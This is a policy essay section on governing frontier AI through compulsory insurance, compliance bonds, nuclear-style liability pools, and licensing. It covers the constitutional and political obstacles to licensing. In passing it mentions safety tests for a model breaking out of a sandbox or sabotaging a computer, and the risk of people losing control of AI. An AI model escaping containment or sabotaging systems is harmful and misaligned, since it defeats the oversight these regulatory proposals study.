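*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) cites evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to obtain financial cover for their wells. Among small producers, environmental outcomes improved substantially and output fell. This is good evidence that the judgment-proof problem is real, but the result may not carry over to frontier AI, where risks may be harder for an inspector to observe than a leaking well.

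Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion in commercial liability cover. In the example above, adding that much insurance to $20 billion in assets would raise the combined saving to $0.4 billion a year, still less than the cost of the precaution. But Alphabet and Microsoft, among the largest developers, have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay a $20 billion claim themselves. Trout therefore expects insurance to help large developers mainly with other problems, such as overconfident founders, the race for market share, and safety research that no company wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too.

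### How large would a compliance bond have to be?

A compliance bond deters a violation if

bond × chance of detection > gain from the violation.

If a secret training run would bring a company $5 billion and inspectors have a 10% chance of detecting it, the bond has to exceed $50 billion to deter it. With a 50% chance of detection, anything over $10 billion is enough.

The current bills rely mainly on fines. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026), so a violation that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine would be at most $36.5 million, less than 1% of a $5 billion gain.

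But if tying up the money costs a company 4% a year more than the money earns, a $50 billion bond costs $2 billion a year. Doubling the chance of detection to 20% would halve the required bond and save $1 billion a year, nearly 28 times the $36 million estimated earlier for 72 evaluators at six companies. A licensing authority should therefore pay for better inspection before it asks for bigger bonds.

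Mistakes also become more expensive as the bond grows. If an honest company wrongly forfeits a $50 billion bond once in a hundred years, that costs it $500 million a year on average. Forfeiture should therefore depend on facts that both sides can check, such as an undeclared cluster, deleted logs or a refused visit. A bond is poorly suited to enforcing a trend trigger, which noise can set off, or a duty as vague as "train safely". A company that reports its own violation should lose much less than one that hides it. The regulator should take the money in steps, because a company that has lost the whole bond has no more of it to lose by continuing the violation.

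A valuable license already works like a bond. If a company earns $20 billion a year from licensed models, a six-month suspension costs it $10 billion, and the company doesn't have to set any money aside. A separate bond is most useful when the regulator would hesitate to suspend the license, perhaps because hospitals rely on the model, or when the company earns little because it keeps its best models for internal use.

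### Bonds for unknown damage

In 1990, the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed using bonds to deal with uncertainty about a project's environmental effects. Before starting, the developer would deposit the cost of the worst damage that current evidence allows, and the deposit would earn interest. The regulator would return part of the money whenever the developer showed that the worst outcome was impossible or less harmful than feared, and would spend the rest on any damage that occurred. The developer would carry the burden of proof and have a financial reason to pay for research into the project's effects.

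This is attractive for AI because companies control most of the evidence. But the worst outcome that current evidence allows may be human extinction, so the deposit would have no upper limit. In 1993 the economists Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy identified more general problems with bonds. Companies may not have the cash, a regulator may be tempted to keep a deposit unfairly, and the law limits what such contracts can impose. Frontier AI meets few of the conditions they listed under which bonds work best, while coal mines meet most of them.

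| Condition | Coal mine | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of damage is well understood | Mostly, except for polluted water | No |
| The regulator can observe what the company does | Yes | In part |
| There are few companies to manage | No | Yes |
| The bond has a fixed end date | Roughly | No, because copies of a model can last indefinitely |
| The possible outcomes and their probabilities are known | Mostly | No |
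| The damage is reversible | Mostly | Not in the worst cases |
| The bond is fairly small | Yes | No, if it has to cover a catastrophe |

Securing a bankrupt developer's AI systems is one cleanup job with a predictable cost. Someone has to keep guarding the weights and running the halt system until a licensed buyer takes over or staff delete every copy of the weights. Paying 200 people for a year at $500,000 each, including support, would cost $100 million. Every license should require a bond for this kind of work, held outside the company so that its creditors can't claim the money.

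### Who would owe the money?

Liability law determines what an insurer has to cover. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's liability rule for unintended actions ambitious, and it seems to fit incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill also includes civil penalties for violations. A developer that is held liable can pay only if it has enough assets or insurance, so the liability rule would work best alongside compulsory cover.

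The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model law based on strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. This would help where the company holds the evidence. The law would apply when a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If it published a model's weights, it would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. But the compute threshold would exclude efficient newer models, and the outline doesn't include compulsory insurance.

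An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit developers' liability for harms on a similar scale if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer could also meet the bill's safety requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's. Limiting liability would weaken companies' incentive to prevent the largest accidents, where they already have too little at stake.

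*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a better bargain, in which developers could choose oversight by a government-authorized private body and in return get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The public would get some inspection in exchange for the lawsuits victims give up. But a private body that approves a careless developer doesn't have to pay for the harm. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar criticism of independent verification organizations and prefers compulsory liability insurance. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars prevent crashes, and they want accurate ratings because they pay the claims.

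The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, would make both developers and the businesses that deploy AI liable for harm, restrict contract terms that limit liability, and require foreign providers to register an agent in the United States. In October 2026, a House Democrat released draft legislation that would make it easier to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

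### What insurers cover now

Businesses already have some cover for ordinary AI mistakes. Trout found in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most problems seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. If an AI agent writes faulty code, for example, the developer's professional liability policy might pay. But few policies mention AI at all, so an insurer can argue that it never agreed to cover AI. Policies also almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and their limits for a single claim are far too low to cover a catastrophe.

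Some insurers now exclude AI risks from their policies, while specialists and start-ups move in to cover them, according to Trout (2026) in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers have helped to spread building and fire codes by grading how rigorously each community enforces them and setting premiums to match. Insurers could do something similar for AI, and a retreat would lose that benefit.

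Insurers offer little cover for AI risks so far. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had just agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement, and 0.3% of the harm in the earlier example. If a license required $20 billion of cover now, probably no insurer would sell it, and the requirement would amount to a ban. A licensing law should start with a lower requirement and raise it as a market develops, or set up a pool.

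### Copying the nuclear pool

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) makes the fullest case for following the nuclear precedent. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only developers would be liable, up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance. The cap keeps premiums affordable. Trout argues that raising it much above $200 billion would make companies scale back their activity rather than take more care, but gives no data for this figure. A $200 billion cap is also about ten times what commercial insurers could provide, so a pool or the government would have to cover most of it.

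Trout also makes an argument about inspection, based on nuclear insurance. When ordinary insurers compete, the one that most underestimates a risk offers the lowest price and wins the customer. They also hesitate to pay for safety research that their rivals can use. Nuclear insurers avoid both problems by pooling their money, and they send specialized engineers to inspect the plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up a separate institute that also inspects them. When the company that ran the Peach Bottom plant ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

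Trout's 2025 paper recommends requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they own together. A developer could not satisfy the rule with an insurer that it alone owned. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that the mutual also enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in such ideas but didn't fund the 2025 research.

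*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest. Another design, summarized by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make the other frontier companies pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owed its victims. This would provide more money for victims and give each company a reason to watch its rivals.

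But a pool of six AI companies would be much weaker than the nuclear industry's pool of 95 reactors. Each company would have to promise about $2.6 billion to match the nuclear pool. Raising $200 billion would take about $33 billion from each, and one bankruptcy would leave a large gap. A disaster at one developer would also make investors pull out of the others, just when those companies had to pay into the pool. Spreading payments over several years, as the nuclear pool does, would help.

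The members would also have to agree on when the pool pays. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much coverage to provide at each level of severity. A reactor accident has a location and a measurable release of radiation, but if a criminal uses advice from three companies' models to make a pathogen, each company can blame the others.

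Insurance can make a company more secretive. Trout cites critics of regulation by insurers, who have found policies that encouraged companies to hide information or complete checklists just to avoid liability. A license should void any policy term that discourages a company from reporting incidents, and should entitle the regulator to the insurer's inspection reports.

Catastrophe bonds are another source of money, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* names them among the tools that frontier AI may need. Unlike a bond that a developer can forfeit, a catastrophe bond is funded by investors, who put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes to whoever issued the bond, usually an insurer. The first catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks, sold in 2023, each raised $150 million or less. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because disasters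 such as earthquakes rarely cause stock market crashes, but an AI disaster might well cause one. Investors also seldom inspect anything, so the bonds would add money without adding oversight.

### Harm that money can't repair

Some accidents would be too large for any of these arrangements to cover. All American property and casualty insurers together have spare funds of only about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests making developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. If a developer's conduct caused a modest accident but also risked an uninsurable disaster, a court could add punitive damages for that risk.

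Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of a modest accident and a one in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is

0.00001 × $100 trillion = $1 billion.

To make the developer face that loss through the 1% of cases that reach a court, punitive damages would have to be

$1 billion / 0.01 = $100 billion.

A company with $20 billion can't pay this, so the judgment-proof problem returns. Weil would also require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models, but the sums soon exceed what insurers can offer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), another paper by Trout, adds that warning accidents linked to the larger risk may be hard to find. It argues for a government insurance program that charges developers a fee based on risk and spends the money on safety research. Developers would pay the fee even if they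 never had a warning accident, and there would be fewer lawsuits. But the program depends on accurate prices, and the fee in this example would be a hundred times higher if the chance of disaster were really one in 1,000.

No bond can compensate for an irreversible catastrophe. If AI killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or be paid, and if people permanently lost control of AI, no court could enforce a claim. Even a smaller disaster could ruin the insurers, banks and governments that had guaranteed the money. A company would also lose the same bond whether its model killed a thousand people or a billion, so the threat of forfeiture doesn't grow with the harm.

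A bond can still discourage violations, like connecting a dangerous model to the internet, that might lead to such a disaster. The regulator would have to take the money for the violation itself, before any harm occurred. If it doubts that a training run will avoid causing irreversible harm, it should refuse the license, however large the bond.

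## Would licensing survive in court, and whom would it favor?

A developer denied a license would probably sue. In the United States, it would first argue that the licensing requirement violates the First Amendment. If publishing a model is speech, a license is permission to speak, which courts seldom let the government require. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output counts as speech.

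### Is a model speech?

The closest precedent is Daniel Bernstein's challenge to American export rules in the 1990s. The rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a license to publish a program called Snuffle, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the license requirement was an unlawful restraint on source code, the text that programmers write and read. It did not extend the protection to object code, which only machines read. The ruling isn't binding because the court later withdrew it, and the government relaxed the rules.

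*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI. Engineers write and discuss training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably protects them. The weights are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and people don't discuss them individually. Safety rules can also apply to work that communicates ideas, as when a builder following an architect's drawings has to put in fire exits. The paper also appeared as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, and its publisher calls it a starting point.

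Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for much wider protection. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court protected social media companies' choices about which posts to show. Bartholdi thinks the same protection covers a developer's choice of training data and guardrails. That may go too far, because *Moody* dealt with rules that people had written, and one justice asked in a separate opinion whether a company that leaves such decisions to an AI is still expressing anything. But Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that a person writes with a model's help, and they advise legislators to assume a high level of protection.

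### A license as a prior restraint

A prior restraint, such as a licensing scheme for speech, stops speech before it happens. Courts will accept such a scheme if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and requires the government to justify a refusal. These conditions come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them.

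The last condition, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator, is a problem for AI licensing. A regulator that knows less than the company needs the applicant to carry that burden, as in drug law. If a court treated the model as speech, the regulator might have to prove that it was dangerous. This is arguable, because in 1990 three justices thought that a city licensing adult businesses did not have to carry the burden, since its officials weren't judging what any particular film said.

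The outcome in court therefore depends largely on what the safety tests examine. A court could apply strict scrutiny if a test examines the text a model produces, such as an explanation of how to grow a pathogen, rather than its actions, such as breaking out of a sandbox. Strict scrutiny requires a narrow rule that serves a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. Mark and Scher find some hope in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, without proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack.

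Courts have been more willing to uphold rules about software that acts. In 2000 an appeals court let the government require registration from the sellers of a program that told customers when to trade currency futures, partly because customers were supposed to follow it mechanically. An AI agent that carries out tasks without anyone reading its output is more like that program than like a book.

### Why research is harder to license

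A rule that scientists may not publish a training method until an official clears it is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. To win such a case, the government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

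The government met that standard in 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The damage a hydrogen bomb could do was well known, but to block publication of a training method, the government would have to rely mostly on forecasts of harm.

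A license to run experiments is easier to defend, because a researcher who needs permission to use 100,000 chips can still publish anything. California's SB 27 would limit how companies use their computers and models, but not what anyone writes about the results. A developer could still challenge it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that singled out newspapers, and the developer could argue that it needs computing power as newspapers need paper and ink. California could answer that the tax only raised money, while the bill's cap addresses a danger specific to these companies.

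### Reports that companies must write

Rules that make a company say something also raise First Amendment questions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

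Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the outcome may depend on which standard applies. Courts are lenient about purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures, but recent decisions have widened what counts as controversial. The judge in xAI's case used a stricter test for commercial speech, under which the court considers whether the law demands more than it needs. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts tied to the product instead of judgments.

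That is a problem for safety cases, which consist largely of judgments. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court treated the reports as compelled speech even though companies could keep them confidential. An assessment of whether a model could sabotage a computer should be easier to defend, since it isn't an opinion about anyone's speech. Even so, a cautious legislature would require logs, measurements and raw test results, and have the regulator draw the conclusions.

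### Authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license AI models in general. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand reports from developers, lets presidents secure supplies for defense, but little in it would let them keep a product off the market.

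The government has a stronger legal position under export law. Lawfare describes the June 2026 export controls as the first the United States had applied to an AI model. The export statute expressly covers software, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from ordinary administrative review. A developer challenging the controls would therefore have to rely mainly on the Constitution, and Bernstein's case would be an obvious place to start.

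Even a new AI agency with clear authority could be slow to issue rules. The White House may review a major proposed rule for up to 90 days. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the White House may take another 90 days to review the final version. If both reviews run the full 90 days, the process takes seven to twelve months, plus the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress can waive both White House review and public comment. Courts have also let agencies skip public comment for good cause, as with a 2003 rule on revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk.

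Congress could let private verification organizations do the testing. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps run, because the company answers to a federal agency. A similar arrangement should survive a court challenge if the regulator makes the final decision on each license.

### Inspections and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant before officials search a business. *New York v. Burger* (1987) sets out an exception. Police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Supreme Court allowed this because junkyards were a closely regulated industry, and it set three conditions:

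- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Warrantless inspections are necessary for the rules to work.
- The law tells owners to expect inspections and limits their time, place and scope.

The Supreme Court has recognized only four industries as closely regulated: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. In 2015 it refused to add hotels, although cities license them, because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Frontier AI has a stronger case than hotels on risk, but almost no history of close regulation. A licensing law would start one, but a court might not consider that enough.

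A law that didn't depend on *Burger* would be safer in court. Inspectors can get an administrative warrant without evidence of a crime by showing that a visit follows a reasonable general plan. The hotel case also allows officers, while a judge considers the owner's objection, to guard records they fear someone will alter. An AI law could similarly require a company to freeze its logs, the evidence most likely to disappear, as soon as inspectors ask for them.

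Trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the use and disclosure of data it had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that the company could have a claim for data submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not where the law had warned it of disclosure. An AI statute should therefore specify from the start what inspectors may see and what they may publish. Showing a secret to an inspector who must keep it confidential is much safer than publishing it. Federal employees who leak trade secrets already commit a crime, and the law should extend that penalty to private evaluators.

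The table orders the main designs from safest to riskiest. Courts have decided very little of this, so the order is a judgment.

| Requirement | Main objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential records of chips, computing power and incidents | Compelled speech; trade secrets | Fairly safe if limited to facts |
| License for large training runs | A burden on speech, like the tax on ink | Fairly safe if based on size and security |
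| License to offer a model to customers | Prior restraint | Defensible with clear standards, deadlines and appeals |
| License to publish weights | Prior restraint; the public's right to receive information | Somewhat weaker, because it controls publication |
| Published opinions about risk | Compelled speech | Doubtful |
| Permission to publish research | Classic prior restraint | Weakest |

### State or federal licenses?

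A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump issued an order in December 2025 that sought to preempt state AI laws, followed in March by a framework urging Congress to set a national standard. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested both moves, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). EPIC is right that an executive order can't do this by itself, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because an agency can override state law where Congress has given it that power.

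Congress could settle the matter, but it is divided. House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act's three-year freeze on state laws within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the midterm results to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

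The best argument for a single federal license is that a model is the same product everywhere. Fifty regulators would repeat the same tests, and the strictest could hold up a release nationwide. States reply that Congress has passed nothing. The Constitution gives them some room to act. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. California could probably set conditions for models sold there and for training by companies based there.

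Nuclear law shows why a federal statute has to be precise about which state laws it displaces. States may not regulate the radiation safety of reactors, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had justified it by the cost of storing waste. If Congress reserved only AI "safety" for itself, a state could try to limit data centers or computing power on economic grounds.

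### The case that licenses protect incumbents

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, makes the economic case against licensing. Lyons argues that a certificate would give false security because a language model, unlike a drug, can behave in ways nobody has thought to test. Testing before release is also expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic can afford it more easily than a startup can. Developers would also make their products more alike to satisfy the same tests. Lyons notes that companies have often sought regulation because they found competition inconvenient, but doesn't question Sam Altman's sincerity in asking for licenses in 2023.

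Lyons prefers liability and self-restraint to licensing, pointing out that Anthropic itself found the danger in Mythos and held the model back, though no law required it to. This is a fair point about one company, but self-restraint doesn't help with a less careful developer, and liability doesn't help with one that can't pay for the harm it causes.

Other critics worry that the licensing power would come to be used politically. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that a checkpoint designed with good intentions becomes a political tool for the next administration. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI approver to punish companies that are out of political favor. The unpublished standards of 2026 make both fears more reasonable.

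Delay can also help foreign rivals. The day after Anthropic withdrew its models in June, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access, Lawfare reports. A license that only American companies need could push customers toward models that no American regulator has examined.

### What nuclear licensing really cost

Critics often point to nuclear power, where costs rose for decades under ever closer regulation. The licensing review itself is cheap by comparison. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), a combined license to build and operate a plant took an average of 89,261 staff hours, plus about $5 million for contractors. At $317 an hour, that comes to

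89,261 × $317 + $5.02 million ≈ $33 million.

The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, so a review of that size would be about 0.1% of the total. Applicants spend far more on their own work than on the review. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent over $500 million preparing its design application, although it would have needed to do some of that engineering anyway.

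Rules can also raise the cost of construction. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined why American plants became more expensive. From 1976 to 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They also studied the containment building from 1976 to 2017 and found that on-site safety oversight explained about 30% of its rise in cost, design changes another 30%, and worsening on-site performance most of the rest. In one survey of workers, crews were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management, missing tools and overcrowding.

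The 30% figure does not measure the whole effect of regulation. Some of the design changes also served safety, and the construction costs the study modeled for this building were only 3% to 4% of a plant's total. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that the main cost comes from the designs. Europe's EPR reactor has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as earlier reactors. So regulation was probably a large cause of the increase, but nobody has shown that it caused most of it.

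Changing plans during construction was especially expensive. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues found in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) that the builders of the Vogtle nuclear plant made 180 small but necessary design changes, each requiring a license amendment. They also attribute the nuclear industry's troubles to rising wages, slower growth in electricity demand and, later, cheap natural gas. An AI license that required an amendment for every retraining would create the same problem as at Vogtle, on a larger scale.

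Staffing also affects how long licensing takes. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. More recently, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its technical review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, supports mandatory vetting of AI models but doubts that the federal testing center can afford to assess them systematically. A licensing law that didn't raise the center's budget would mostly create a backlog of applications.

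### How many companies would a license reach?

Supporters of the bills answer that small companies have nothing to fear, which is true of the heaviest duties. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would include only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, and SB 27 would cover about five companies. Tech Times names four developers that would face audits under the Great American AI Act: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A rule that applies only to the largest companies gives their smaller rivals an advantage, the opposite of what Lyons fears.

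The answer is weaker for AB 1, because a well-funded startup can reach the AB 1 threshold of $100 million a year in research spending. If a startup at that threshold had to pay for a review as expensive as a reactor's, the $33 million cost would take a third of its research budget.

Fees can correct some of licensing's bias toward large companies. In 2025 the NRC set a rate of $148 an hour for companies developing advanced reactors, less than half its normal rate, as Congress had required. An AI regulator could base fees on revenue, so that small applicants would pay almost nothing. It would be harder to keep the largest companies from shaping the tests around their own methods. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

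### When the regulator gives way

The opposite danger is that companies and their political allies weaken the regulator. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes an early alliance between electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and the congressional committee that oversaw it. In 1956 the commission was still reviewing the safety of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, when its chair agreed to attend the groundbreaking. The commission then issued the permit, although its expert advisers had found too little information to conclude that the plant would be safe. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing any radiation.

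Congress created the NRC to end that conflict, but the agency still depends on politicians for its budget. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut that budget by a third unless the NRC changed how it regulated. The oversight system that followed won praise from both the nuclear industry and one of its prominent critics, so political pressure doesn't always make regulation worse.

Pressure on the NRC has increased since 2025. One executive order gave the White House power to review the agency's rules before publication. The agency can no longer share early drafts with the public, which now has 30 days to comment on proposals. A second order required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and set deadlines for licensing. President Trump also fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who had chaired the agency when it chose its approach to fusion. Longstreth and colleagues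 see gains in speed, but warn that the public will trust new reactors only if the NRC remains visibly independent.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also faces financial pressure because it depends on fees from the companies it regulates. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* proposes fixed caps on what the agency charges for its services. Once a review reaches the cap, the applicant stops paying for further questions, which gives the agency a reason not to ask them.

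AI companies have a stake in nuclear regulation because their data centers need electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify weaker nuclear rules. According to Just Security, AI companies are likely to be the main customers for small reactors and to have great influence over a compliant regulator. The same companies would hold the licenses under an AI law, and their regulator would start with no record of independence.

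Lawsuits would also tend to push an AI regulator toward approval, because a developer can sue over a refusal, but usually nobody has both the right and the money to challenge the approval of a dangerous model. Nuclear law partly corrects this by letting people who live near a proposed reactor demand a hearing. An AI statute could give a similar right to state attorneys general and registered evaluators, with a short deadline so that rivals couldn't use it to stall a release.
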